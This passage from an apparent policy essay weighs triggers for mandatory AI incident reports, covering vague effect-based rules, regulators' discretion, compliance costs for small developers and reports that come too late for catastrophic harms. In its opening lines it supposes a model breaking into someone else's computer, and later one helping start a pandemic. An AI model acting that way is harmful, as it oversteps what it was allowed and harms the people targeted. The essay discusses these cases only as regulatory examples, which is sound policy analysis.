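A rule that required both conditions would probably miss every case in the table, while one that required either would cover all five, including the harmless model. Under either rule, a model breaking into someone else's computer would not by itself require a report. Requiring one would mean adding such break-ins to a list of events that companies must always report.

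### Vague, expensive or too late

The effect version is vague, as the navigation app example shows. Drivers crash while following directions every day, and it isn't clear when the directions "contributed". The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 had a similar problem. It forbids getting information from a computer "without authorization", which, read literally, could cover someone who uses a partner's password. Prosecutors charged people for breaking a website's terms of service before courts narrowed the law. Federal courts have also blocked laws on election deepfakes in Hawaii and California because their breadth could deter parody and satire. A duty to file a report is easier to defend than a criminal penalty or a ban on speech, but companies still need to know what to report.

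Broad rules also give officials more choice about whom to pursue. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps to demand incident reports and also leads an agency that can investigate the companies that file them. A company might reasonably fear that an honest report will be used as evidence against it. Aviation's no-blame principle addresses this problem, and a limit on liability would too, but a careless company shouldn't escape all consequences just by reporting.

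Compliance would cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. A rule that costs $200,000 a year to follow would take 0.04% of revenue at a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 10% at a company with $2 million in revenue. But exempting small companies would exempt the pharmacy model. One compromise is to require audits and detailed safety plans only from large companies, and reports of serious harm from everyone. The small company would still have to keep records and investigate complaints, which a company selling medical instructions arguably should do anyway.

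The most serious objection to effect-based triggers is that they act after harm has occurred. In the pharmacy example, a report after 10 hospital cases could still protect the other 20 patients. But if a model helped someone start a pandemic, the first report could come too late to contain it. A rule for harms of that kind has to apply before any harm occurs, so it has to rely on compute, capability tests or another imperfect proxy.
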